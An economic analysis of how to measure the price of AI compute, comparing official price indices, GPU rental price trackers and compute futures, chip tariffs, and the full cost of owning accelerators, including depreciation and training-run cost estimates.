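Even a large error of this kind would explain only part of the gap between official prices and chip price-performance. Correcting the flat server index by 2.6 points would show prices falling 2.6 percent a year. Correcting it by the gap for televisions, the largest of the four, would show them falling about 14 percent a year. Epoch AI's trend implies a fall of 31 percent a year. Unless the error for AI servers is more than twice the error for televisions, much of the difference must have other causes. The server index excludes imports and includes machines without accelerators,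 and even AI servers contain parts that improve slowly. Epoch AI also measures peak speed, which may grow faster than the value buyers place on a chip.

An error more than twice as large is possible, though. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared the two statistical methods on the prices that companies post for using AI models over the internet. These prices are for a service, not hardware, but they show what happens when a market improves mainly through new products. The data include 21,024 prices from 86 providers. For the hedonic index, Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on public benchmarks.

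Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model methods show prices falling by 0.07 a year in logarithms, or about 7 percent, while the hedonic index falls by 0.51 a year, or about 40 percent. The average posted price rose, so the hedonic decline comes entirely from improvement in the models available. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when developers released several much stronger models. The prices of existing models barely changed in those months, so the matched-model methods did not capture the improvement.

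Accelerators have a similar pattern, with long flat stretches and a jump when buyers switch to a new generation. Zhu estimates that matched-model methods missed 86 percent of the decline in the price of AI services (interval 37 to 97 percent). If they missed the same share of a 31 percent annual fall in the cost of chip performance, measuring both in logarithms, an official index would show a fall of only about 5 percent a year. A modest increase in the price of other server parts would then be enough to make the index flat.

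Hedonic results can be fragile too. The 95 percent interval for Zhu's main estimate runs from 0.11 to 0.89. Zhu also flagged six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data. Excluding those benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one treatment of measurement error it lowered the estimated rate of decline by 0.40. A chip's quality is easier to measure than a language model's capability, because the chip's speed and memory are on its specification sheet. But an official agency would still have to decide which specifications to include and defend that choice for years.

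The decline did not continue throughout Zhu's period, since the hedonic index did not fall from January to July 2026. The data also did not establish any quality-adjusted decline in the price of a completed task, as opposed to the price of a unit of text.

### Dearer memory

Quality error is a poor explanation for the sudden rise in official prices during 2026. If an index misses about the same amount of improvement every year, its level will be too high, but its growth will not suddenly speed up. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's investment deflator rose 1.6 percent between 2024 and 2025, then 3.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026 alone. A new generation of chips could change the size of the error, but part of the acceleration is probably real.

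General inflation accounts for some of the increase. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, prices for all imports except fuel rose 4.2 percent over the 12 months to June 2026, while prices for imported computers and electronic products rose 8 percent. In February 2026, import prices for capital goods, which include machinery and computers, had their largest monthly increase since the bureau began publishing the index monthly in 1988. The bureau named computers and semiconductors among the causes.

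Soto and colleagues describe high-bandwidth memory as an increasingly binding constraint on AI and suggest tracking its cost through Korean export prices. Samsung and SK Hynix, both Korean, supply about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main working memory in computers, and most of its high-bandwidth memory. The Bank of Korea publishes export price indices for DRAM and for semiconductors in general, so this measure is also official. The DRAM index is only a proxy for the cost of high-bandwidth memory, because DRAM also includes memory for phones and laptops, and accelerator makers may negotiate separate prices for high-bandwidth memory.

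The US import figures fit this explanation loosely. Prices for computer accessories, which probably include memory modules, rose 23 percent between February and June 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Import Price Index (End Use): Semiconductors* (2026) rose only 3.5 percent between January and May. If memory is behind the increase, the effect appears mostly in the prices of finished modules and boards.

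How much a rise in memory prices raises the price of an accelerator depends on the seller's pricing. Memory makes up about half of the $6,400 that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia spends to produce a B200. If memory doubled in price, the chip would cost about $3,200 more to make. If the chip sells for $32,000, Nvidia could cover the added cost by raising the price 10 percent. To keep its gross margin at 80 percent, it would have to raise the price 50 percent, to $48,000.

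An official index could show such an increase within months if its sample included the hardware, but Epoch AI's series could miss it. If accelerator prices rose 5 percent in a year, in line with the deflator, and Epoch AI did not record the increase, the true nominal growth in price-performance would be 38 percent instead of 45, a small correction. But import prices for computers and semiconductors rose 11 percent between June and October 2026, an annual rate of 37 percent. If accelerator prices rose that fast for a year, price-performance would grow by only about 6 percent.

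## The case for cloud rental prices

The rental price of a GPU-hour covers the chip and everything needed to run it, including the server, network, building, electricity and the owner's expected return on investment. Renters can get this price by asking for a quote, and for a startup or university that will never own a server, it is the cost of compute.

A rental price also requires no assumption about how long the hardware will last. The rent already reflects the owner's estimate, and the owner bears the loss if it is wrong. Outsiders often dispute these estimates. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 financial analysts were still criticizing cloud companies for spreading the cost of their GPUs over six years. A few months later, some customers were renewing H100 contracts through 2028, six years after the chip's release.

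Rents are also the most current measure. Some rental trackers publish a new price every hour, while the producer and import indices are monthly and Epoch AI's series is quarterly. Rents are also easy to turn into a training budget, by multiplying the hourly price by the number of chip-hours a run takes. At 40 percent utilization, a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP per second, roughly the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, takes about 690,000 hours to do 10^24 FLOP. At $2.60 an hour, the run costs $1.8 million.

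The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, has begun to study cloud rental prices. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) quotes an argument by Federico Bandi that the price of compute reflects both the cost of building and running data centers and the value of the work they do. That makes rental prices informative, but they can also rise when costs haven't.

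### Contracts and sellers

The price of a GPU-hour depends heavily on the contract. Short-term rentals include on-demand capacity, spot capacity and contracts of less than three months. Providers usually fix the on-demand price and let occupancy (the share of hours in which the hardware is in use or rented out) vary. They cut the price when too many machines are idle and raise it when all are taken. On-demand prices therefore stay flat for long periods and then change suddenly, and SemiAnalysis considers occupancy a better day-to-day indicator of demand than price.

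Most GPU rentals by value are under longer contracts, which providers and customers negotiate privately. Smaller AI developers typically sign for one to three years. According to SemiAnalysis, the one-year price responds fastest to a shortage because it reflects demand from both ordinary customers and large buyers who need more than they have reserved. Four- and five-year contracts go mainly to leading AI developers, which rent clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts at a time (roughly 24,000 or 48,000 GB300 chips).

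Rental prices also depend on the seller. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, specialize in renting out GPUs. Marketplaces list machines that belong to many owners.

### How trackers collect rental prices

The easiest method is to copy the prices that providers post online, which a program can do every hour. But a posted price is only an offer, and according to SemiAnalysis, providers often don't change it until contract prices have moved.

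Marketplace offers come from many small owners and change more often. They also need more cleaning, because the same machine can appear on several sites and some listings are unreliable. Completed trades exclude offers that nobody accepts, but a tracker can use only those it can access. Surveys can cover private contracts, but they take time, and respondents may have an interest in reporting a high or low price.

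The rules for combining prices can matter as much as the prices. The fullest public example is a draft rule book, CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), for an hourly index of on-demand offers from 15 named providers. It excludes hyperscalers. The formula is a weighted average:

index = Σ (weight × quote) ÷ Σ weight

The index weights all quotes equally but caps each provider at 25 percent of the total weight. Suppose one provider posts 60 quotes at $2.00 and four others post 10 each at $3.00. A simple average gives $2.40. The cap cuts the large provider's weight from 60 percent to 25 percent, which raises the index to $2.75, an increase of about 15 percent.

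When a provider's quote is missing, CF Benchmarks reuses the last one for up to 24 hours. It drops a provider whose average price moves more than 33 percent from the last accepted figure or is more than 60 percent from the panel median. This protects the index from data errors, but it can also hide a real price increase. If a provider raised its price from $2.40 to $3.30 in one step, CF Benchmarks would drop it. If the other providers' median was $2.50, the provider could return only at $3.25 or less. When fewer than five providers remain, the index repeats its previous value.

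### Three publishers, four indices

SemiAnalysis publishes two measures of H100 rental prices. The first is a monthly survey of one-year contracts, which covers more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers of compute and reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. SemiAnalysis checks the answers against transaction data and deals it helps to arrange. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the second measure, an hourly index that combines posted prices with the survey results.

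Silicon Data (2025) announced a daily H100 index built from 3.5 million prices on rental platforms. The company adjusts these prices for GPU version, location and platform conditions, similar to how official price indices adjust for quality. Ornn, a startup founded in 2025, bases its index on completed trades instead. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans futures based on Ornn's prices and describes the index as the first to use only completed transactions.

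| | SemiAnalysis composite | SemiAnalysis one-year index | Silicon Data | Ornn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces, resellers and, for the H100, a survey | Survey of providers, buyers and sellers | Prices on rental platforms | Completed trades |
| Contract length | Spot and longer contracts combined | One year | On demand | Spot |
| Adjustment for configuration | Separate index for each chip | H100 only | GPU version, location and platform | Separate series for each chip |
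| Treatment of gaps | Carries the last price forward for a limited time | No published rule in the index's launch report | No rule in the launch announcement | No rule in ICE's announcement |
| Revisions | Inputs and settings may change | Monthly updates, no stated revision rule | No rule in the launch announcement | No rule in ICE's announcement |
| Disclosure | Outline of the method, without weights | Number of participants and percentile range | Factors adjusted for, without amounts | Type of data and chips covered |

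SemiAnalysis designs its composite index so that a provider joining or leaving does not move it by itself. The company also rejects implausibly large price changes and phases in survey results. But an outsider would need the weights and the exact limits to reproduce the index. CF Benchmarks publishes such details, although its index was still a draft when it released them.

### How far the trackers disagree

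In January 2026, the last month for which SemiAnalysis lists all three prices, a one-year H100 contract cost $1.50 to $2.05 an hour, on-demand rental cost $2.20 to $3.00, and the composite was $2.82. The middle of the on-demand range was about 46 percent above the middle of the one-year range for the same chip, month and publisher, with on-demand customers paying extra to be able to stop renting at any time.

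Payment terms account for little of that gap. The one-year price typically assumes that the customer pays 25 percent in advance. At a 10 percent cost of capital, paying early adds about 1 to 2 percent to the price.

The two SemiAnalysis series differ even more over time. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the midpoint of the one-year range rose 38 percent, from $1.70 to $2.35. The composite slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 over the same period, so a forecaster who used it would have missed the increase. On-demand capacity had sold out by February, and providers were probably leaving their posted prices alone because they had nothing left to rent.

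Prices differ even more between sellers. A third-party guide, *Silicon Data GPU Rental Index*, puts the H100 at about $2.60 an hour from neoclouds and marketplaces in spring 2026, and about $7.40 from hyperscalers. At the hyperscaler price, the 10^24-FLOP training run would cost $5.1 million instead of $1.8 million. Few customers with a job that size would pay the posted rate, so the actual gap is probably smaller.

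These figures are also hard to reconcile with the SemiAnalysis composite, which gives hyperscalers more weight than other providers. Even if the $7.40 price had only a fifth of the weight and the $2.60 price had the rest, the average would be $3.56, and the composite has stayed well below that. Either SemiAnalysis records much lower hyperscaler prices or the contract survey lowers its index substantially.

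SemiAnalysis listed a composite price of $3.68 an hour for Nvidia's newer B200 for April 2026. Around the same time, it reported that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s at Amazon, almost four times as much.

### The split of May 2026

The clearest disagreement was between Ornn's and Silicon Data's H100 indices, both of which investors can follow on Bloomberg terminals. In May 2026, Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported a 63 percent rise in Ornn's data over the previous month. Late that month, Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, posted a chart of both indices. According to the guide, Ornn's had jumped to about $3.20 and then fallen to $2.63, while Silicon Data's had risen gradually to $2.64.

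The two indices ended a cent apart but took very different paths, so someone who looked only at the final prices would have concluded that they agreed. Ornn's index started at about $1.96 if its 63 percent rise ended at the peak of $3.20.

The guide suggests that the more volatile index covers a narrower part of the market. That is plausible, since a trade-based index can move when the mix of trades changes. Suppose 80 percent of a day's trades are at $2.00 and 20 percent at $4.00, for an average of $2.40. If the shares change to 40 and 60 percent the next day, the average rises to $3.20 even though neither price has changed. An index can correct for this, but only if its publisher has enough information about each trade.

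Silicon Data's smoother line is not necessarily more accurate, though. Posted prices change slowly, so an index of offers can stay steady while buyers bid much more for the few machines available. It would help to know how many trades were behind Ornn's peak and whether customers could rent H100s at Silicon Data's price that week.

As in May, the price series disagreed between December 2025 and January 2026. The guide reports that Silicon Data's H100 price rose 10 percent. The SemiAnalysis composite rose only from $2.81 to $2.82.

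### Why futures need a settlement price

These differences would have direct financial consequences in a futures market. A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. A company that rents GPUs can buy one to protect itself against a price increase, and a cloud provider can sell one to protect itself against a fall. The CFTC expects most compute futures to settle in cash at first, because delivering computing capacity would be difficult. In a cash settlement, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and a published index when the contract ends.

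Suppose a developer needs 1,000 H100s for a 30-day month and buys 1,000 futures contracts at $2.60 an hour, each covering one GPU for 720 hours. Its cloud provider then raises the rent to $3.20. If the contracts settle at $3.20, the developer receives $432,000, which covers the increase. If they settle on a different index at $2.64, it receives $28,800 and is about $403,000 short. Ornn's peak and Silicon Data's closing price in May differed by the same $0.56 an hour.

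An exchange may list only contracts that traders can't easily manipulate. According to CFTC guidance, a cash-settled contract is also much less useful if its settlement price doesn't reliably reflect the value of the underlying commodity. A trader with 10,000 of the contracts in the example would gain $72,000 from each extra cent on the index. Changing a posted offer costs a provider almost nothing, so an index built from offers needs strong safeguards. Moving a trade-based index requires a completed transaction, but that might not cost much either in a thin market.

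In May 2026, CME Group (2026), the largest US futures exchange company, announced futures based on Silicon Data's index of on-demand prices. A week later, ICE announced its contracts based on Ornn's index. ICE also plans futures on an index from NATIVX that restates compute prices in a common energy unit, which ICE says removes the effect of regional differences in power costs. *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) lists Architect as a third competing exchange.

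In August, CME Group set October 5 as the launch date for its H100 and B200 contracts, subject to regulatory review. Ten days later, the CFTC published its request for comment and gave the public until October 20 to respond (Baker Botts, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives*, 2026). The request did not formally postpone the contracts, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval by early October.

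Srinivasan (2026) wrote on October 29 in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses and that exchanges were still preparing to launch. So the CME and ICE contracts do not appear to have begun trading by the end of October.

People can already bet on GPU rents elsewhere. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review of his company's contract, given that the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026). Another prediction market, Polymarket, uses Silicon Data's prices to resolve bets. In October, *Injective launches ‘Super Intelligence Compute Index’ tracking GPU rentals* (Bulusu, 2026) described an index of five Nvidia GPUs that also lets traders take positions on rents.

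If the exchange contracts attract enough trading, futures will show forecasters what prices buyers and sellers are willing to agree on for later months, while today's rental indices show only current prices. A large enough market could also improve the settlement indices, because traders with money at stake would have reason to challenge errors.

### Objections to rental prices

The market for short-term rentals may be too thin for its prices to represent the cost of AI compute. SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out from February through April 2026, and a posted price is a poor measure of cost when customers can't rent at it. The CFTC's preliminary view is that compute markets are fragmented, that most prices come from private deals, and that large companies may have considerable power over them. The CFTC also doubts that compute is standardized or liquid enough yet to resemble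 the commodities that usually support futures.

A survey of one-year contracts partly answers this objection because it covers a larger share of the business, but it doesn't produce a single market price. In March 2026, the middle half of one-year H100 prices ran from $2.00 to $2.70. A buyer with a large order, good credit or a willingness to pay early may get a discount that no public tracker records separately.

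The publishers also have commercial interests in the market they measure. SemiAnalysis sells detailed price data and helps customers find GPUs. Silicon Data's backers include DRW and Jump Trading, trading firms that could profit from an active futures market. Ornn operates a compute exchange as well as its index, according to theCUBE. In comments to the CFTC, Ornn recommended applying existing law flexibly while keeping protections against manipulation and distorted settlement prices (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*).

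None of these ties is evidence that anyone has altered an index. A publisher that wants traders to rely on its prices also has a strong reason to make them accurate. But outsiders can't check a number when they don't know its inputs and weights, and this matters more when the publisher has a commercial stake. Publishing full rules, as CF Benchmarks has done in draft, would help even if the individual prices stayed confidential.

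The most serious objection is that the largest developers rarely pay these rental prices. Google uses its own TPUs, and other leading developers reserve whole clusters for four or five years. They often help design the storage and networking, and many rent bare machines without the software and support that smaller customers need. An on-demand H100 price reflects different services and commitments, so using it to estimate the cost of a leading developer's training run could give a figure several times too high.

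Rental prices can matter even to a company that owns its hardware. If it could rent out an H100 for $2.60 an hour, it gives up that income by using the chip. Statisticians reason similarly when they estimate the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes. This reasoning works for one chip or a small cluster, but rental prices would fall if Google or Microsoft tried to rent out its entire fleet at once. Today's price is therefore a reasonable estimate of the value of a few extra GPU-hours, but it is much less reliable for millions of accelerators that their owners keep for themselves.

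## The case for the full cost of owning hardware

A company that keeps its accelerators for itself pays no hourly rent, but it has capital tied up in the hardware, the hardware loses value, and the company has to power and house the machines. Ownership cost is the sum of these expenses per GPU-hour. It comes closest to what the largest developers spend, because companies such as Google and Meta own much of their hardware. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that owning data centers gave his company a financial advantage over those that pay cloud providers, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026).

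A developer that reserves a cluster for five years doesn't own it, but the provider won't knowingly sign a contract that doesn't cover its own costs. Cloud providers and their investors therefore calculate the cost of ownership too. SemiAnalysis sells them a financial model, the *AI Cloud TCO Model* (TCO stands for total cost of ownership), which calculates the hourly cost of ownership from the servers' upfront price and power draw, the cost of data center space and electricity, and the cost of capital.

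### From the chip to the delivered price

Analysts usually estimate the delivered price from the price of the chip. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared the price of Nvidia's DGX servers with the price of eight separate GPUs. The server cost 1.54 times as much for the P100, 1.69 times for the V100 and 1.66 times for the A100. The paper used the average, 1.64, for every other chip.

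The second step adds the network that links the servers. An estimate that drew on Nvidia's reference design for H100 clusters put it at 19 percent of the whole cluster's cost, or 20 percent for clusters of 4,096 GPUs or more. Dividing the server price by 0.81 therefore gives the price with networking. This is the result for an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000:

| Server price relative to the chip | Source of the ratio | Server, per chip | With networking |
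|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | The hypothetical chip that sells for $40,000, or $50,000 in a server | $32,500 | $40,100 |
| 1.4 | A cost breakdown of Nvidia's H100 server | $36,400 | $44,900 |
| 1.64 | Average for the P100, V100 and A100 | $42,600 | $52,600 |

The highest ratio is probably too high for the biggest buyers. Nvidia sells the DGX as a finished product, with its markup on the whole machine. Large clusters tend to use a plainer design called HGX, for which Cottier and colleagues found little price information. They gave the ratio a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 2.1.

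These totals leave out freight, which should be minor, and duties, which could add far more. If an eight-GPU server weighs 130 kilograms and air freight costs $10 a kilogram, shipping adds about $160 per GPU.

### Duties on chips and servers

Since January 15, 2026, the United States has charged a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips and on articles that contain them, such as servers. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), covers only two narrow bands of chips. Chips in the first band have a total processing performance (the measure Epoch AI uses, here in trillions) between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. Chips in the second have a total processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100 and a memory bandwidth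 between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. Manufacturing Dive reports that a White House fact sheet lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among the chips covered.

Nvidia's newer chips are too fast to fall inside either band. According to Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, which puts its total processing performance near 40,000.

Even chips inside the bands are exempt from the duty if they are going to a US data center, which the proclamation defines as a facility with more than 100 megawatts of new AI load. Chips for repairs, research and development, startups, the public sector, and consumer and civil industrial uses are exempt too. Importers can't reclaim the duty when they re-export a chip, so the duty probably falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to buyers abroad.

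Importers paid little or no duty on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the US in the first half of 2026. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to the data center exemption. The duty's bands may matter as much, since Blackwell chips, which fall outside them, already made up 79 percent of accelerator spending by the end of 2025. If so, ending the exemption would do little unless the government also widened the bands.

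The US semiconductor tariff could change after the Commerce Department updates the president on the data center market. The update was due by July 1, but the department had not published one by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). Stan also cites an industry association's estimate that a 25 percent duty on data center hardware would cost the US economy about $90 billion a year. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that chip companies that don't build in the United States should expect tariffs (*Lutnick*, The Korea Times, 2026).

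The administration proposed a separate set of tariffs in late November 2026 that would exempt servers and chips from most countries. Importers would pay up to 10 percent more on technology from China, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*, and a final decision is due by March 11. The broader chip duty is still to come. *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Taiwan's government says it has negotiated a rate of zero within a quota and at most 15 percent beyond it.

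The amounts at stake are large. For the $32,500 server share in the table:

| Duty | Status in late November 2026 | Added to the delivered price |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chip duty, large US data center | In force, but the data center is exempt | $0 |
| 10% on technology from China | Proposed, as a maximum | $3,250 |
| 15% on Taiwanese chips beyond the quota | Negotiated ceiling for a duty not yet announced | $4,875 |
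| 25% on all AI servers | Possible if the government widens the bands and ends the exemption | $8,125 |

The last case would raise the delivered price by about 20 percent. For now, an analyst pricing a large American cluster can leave out the chip duty.

### The cost of an hour

A delivered price becomes an hourly cost in two steps. Over a year, the owner gives up the return it could have earned on the money in the hardware, and the hardware loses part of its value. Dividing the sum of the two by the hours of actual use gives the hardware cost per hour:

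hourly cost = delivered price × (cost of capital + yearly loss of value) ÷ (8,760 × occupancy) + power and facility costs

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

Suppose an accelerator costs $40,000 installed and the owner's cost of capital is 10 percent. If the hardware is written off in equal amounts over four years, it loses 25 percent of its purchase price each year. The owner's cost in the first year is then $4,000 for capital and $10,000 for lost value, or about $1.60 an hour at full occupancy. Writing it off over six years reduces the annual loss to about 17 percent and the hourly cost to $1.23.

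Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers requires $30 billion of computing hardware and $14 billion of everything else. At those rates, a $40,000 accelerator is rated at about 1.33 kilowatts and needs about $18,700 of building, cooling and electrical equipment. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPUs draw 75 percent of their rated power on average, and that cooling and power distribution add 10 percent to that in the biggest cloud companies' data centers. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 9 cents an hour. The facility, written off over 15 years with the same cost of capital, adds about 36 cents an hour.

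| Hourly cost | 25% yearly loss | 17% yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only, full occupancy | $1.60 | $1.23 |
| Hardware only, 80% occupancy | $2.00 | $1.54 |
| With power and facility, full occupancy | $2.04 | $1.68 |
| With power and facility, 80% occupancy | $2.53 | $2.07 |

The rows that include power and facility costs leave out maintenance, insurance and operating staff. They assume that idle machines use no electricity but still take up space in the building.

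Idle time matters almost as much as the loss of value. At 80 percent occupancy, the same yearly hardware bill covers a fifth fewer hours than at full occupancy, so each hour costs 25 percent more. A 25 percent duty on the server would add about 32 cents an hour if the server loses value at the higher rate and is fully occupied.

The building's expected life affects the cost much less than the chip's does. In October 2026, Microsoft extended the expected life of its offices and data centers from 15 to 25 years, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. In the illustration, that change lowers the cost by 6 cents an hour.

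Analysts have to separate the lifespan of the servers from that of the buildings and power equipment, though. Zuckerberg put the cost of capacity at roughly $15 billion a gigawatt, and Feeley spreads all of it over 5.5 years, the life Meta assumes for its servers. But $15 billion is close to Epoch AI's figure for everything except the computing hardware. If Zuckerberg's figure also excludes that hardware, most of the money went into buildings and power equipment that will outlast several generations of chips.

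The formula gives the cost for one year, and the table shows the first year. The accelerator is worth less in the second year, so the capital cost and any percentage loss are calculated on a smaller amount. An owner that charged the same hourly rate for the hardware's whole life would need $1.44 an hour if that life was four years, or $1.05 if it was six. These rates exclude power and facility costs and assume the hardware is worth nothing at the end.

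### Charging hardware to a training run

A training run may last a few months, and the chips remain useful afterward. Cottier and colleagues therefore amortized the hardware cost, charging each run only for the value its hardware lost during the run.

They assumed that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve. Price-performance in 32-bit arithmetic had been growing by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 38 percent, so a chip would lose about 28 percent of its value each year. They first calculated what the hardware was still worth when training began:

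value at start = acquisition cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

Then they charged the run for its chip-hours:

amortized cost = value at start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

The 0.32 is the annual rate at which the chip loses value at any given moment, calculated as 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. Over a full year it slightly overstates the loss, giving 32 percent instead of 28, but the difference is small for runs of a few months. The shortcut let them use chip-hours, which they could estimate more often than the number of chips or the length of a run.

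An accelerator that cost $40,000 installed and became available a year before training would be worth about $29,000 when training began. Each hour of training on it would then cost $1.07, compared with $1.47 on a new one, excluding electricity.

This method put the cost of the final training run at $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These were the most expensive publicly announced runs at the time. The cost estimates for the models in the study were about twice as high on average when based on cloud rental prices. Buying GPT-4's hardware would have cost $800 million. That is 20 times the amortized figure because the run used the hardware for only a small part of its life.

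On average, accelerators made up 44 percent of the amortized cost of hardware and energy. Other server components made up 29 percent, networking 17 percent and energy 9 percent. The paper's abstract gives lower shares (15 to 22 percent for server components, 9 to 13 percent for networking and 2 to 6 percent for energy) because its total also includes research staff. Readers who mistake the abstract's figures for shares of hardware and energy cost alone will understate the cost of server components, networking and energy.

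Cost estimates for single models are rough. Cottier and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for models trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. The resulting ranges, $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4 and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra, are too wide to show which model cost more. The TPU interval is wider because the researchers had no sale prices for TPUs and instead averaged two figures to get about $5,000 per chip. For the TPU v4, these were a manufacturing cost of $2,200 and a price of $12,100 for a GPU of equal performance.

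The method appears to underestimate costs, based on checks against two models with known costs. For BLOOM, an open model funded by a public grant of known size, the amortized estimate was $0.8 million, compared with $1.2 million calculated from the grant and the training run's share of the project's energy use. For Meta's OPT-175B, the estimate was $0.7 million, compared with $2 million based on the training logbook. However, the logbook's rate of $2,500 an hour may be a rental price, which would make the second comparison unfair.

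The method could also give too low a result, because it leaves out the cost of capital and the data center building. It also charges a run only for the hours it uses, so the cost of idle hours is left out. Adding capital and facility costs at the rates in the illustration would raise GPT-4's $40 million to about $60 million, and also accounting for occupancy of 80 percent would raise it to about $75 million. Both figures are well inside the published interval, but these corrections all raise the estimate.

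GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are also old models. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. Cottier and colleagues take him to mean amortized cost.

The ownership formula can be used to estimate what a training run would cost today. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100 megawatts of its own servers. At Epoch AI's prices, the computing hardware costs $3 billion and the facility $1.4 billion. If the hardware loses 25 percent of its value a year, capital costs 10 percent a year and the servers are fully occupied, the run costs about $260 million for hardware, $58 million for the facility and $14 million for electricity, or roughly $330 million in all. A $1 billion run would need about three such clusters for the same 90 days.

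### How long the hardware lasts

The yearly loss of value is the least certain number in any ownership calculation, because it depends on how long the hardware will be worth running. Companies have to choose a useful life for their hardware in their accounts, and the largest companies choose different ones. Meta extended the life of most of its servers and networking equipment to 5.5 years in January 2025. Feeley, citing Meta's annual report, writes that the change cut depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion.

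Amazon instead shortened its server life from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports this change and puts the combined depreciation of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at about $116 billion a year in June 2026, almost twice the level of two years earlier. It also gives Meta's server life as six years, but Feeley's figure is more specific and probably right.

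Michael Burry, the investor from *The Big Short*, thinks all these useful lives are too long. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports his estimate that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. That is about $59 billion a year, half the depreciation the four companies currently record. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

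The two men are partly talking about different things. Nadella is talking about whether an old chip can still do useful work, and the H100 contracts that run through 2028 are good evidence that it can. Breakdowns do not seem to limit a chip's useful life either. Cottier and colleagues note that a cluster of 384 A100s had one or two failures a week while it trained BLOOM. At two failures a week, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years even if every failure had destroyed a chip, and Nvidia repairs or replaces defective chips under warranty.

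But a working chip can still have lost most of its value. Rajgopal argues that old chips in service prove neither that the accounting is right nor that the investment earns enough. Accounts also spread the loss evenly, while market value may fall fastest at the beginning. This is the share of the original price that remains under three assumptions:

| Age | Equal amounts over 4 years | Equal amounts over 5.5 years | 28% a year (Cottier and colleagues) |
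|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | 82% | 72% |
| 2 years | 50% | 64% | 52% |
| 4 years | 0% | 27% | 28% |
| 6 years | 0% | 0% | 14% |

Meta's schedule and the 28 percent rule give almost the same value after four years, but after two years Meta's schedule gives a value about a fifth higher. A company that buys more hardware every year has mostly young chips, so its books could overstate their value even if 5.5 years is a reasonable estimate of how long they will last.

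Recent market evidence suggests that accelerators lose value more slowly than under any of these schedules. Epoch AI's estimate of the H100's price, for example, fell 13 percent over two years. In the October interview that Feeley describes, Zuckerberg said that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, because compute was still scarce. If an accelerator kept its full value for a year, the hardware in the $40,000 illustration would cost only 46 cents an hour, all of it the cost of capital.

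Building a forecast on that number would be a mistake. Zuckerberg gave no price, and he may have meant what the chip is worth to Meta, not what a buyer would pay. Meta also reports higher profits when it assumes its hardware lasts longer. Epoch AI's estimate is for chips sold by Nvidia, and a used chip normally sells for less than a new one. Most importantly, if the shortage ends, the value that old chips kept in 2026 could disappear within a year or two, and the average loss over their whole life might still be 25 percent a year. For a forecast of several years, 17 to 28 percent a year is a more sensible range than zero.

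Over a chip's whole life, its owner loses the purchase price minus its resale price, and the depreciation schedule only determines how that loss is divided among years. Someone adding up Meta's hardware costs over a decade can therefore mostly ignore the dispute over schedules. The dispute matters much more for the cost of a single model, because a fast schedule assigns more of the loss to the first model trained on the hardware and less to later ones.

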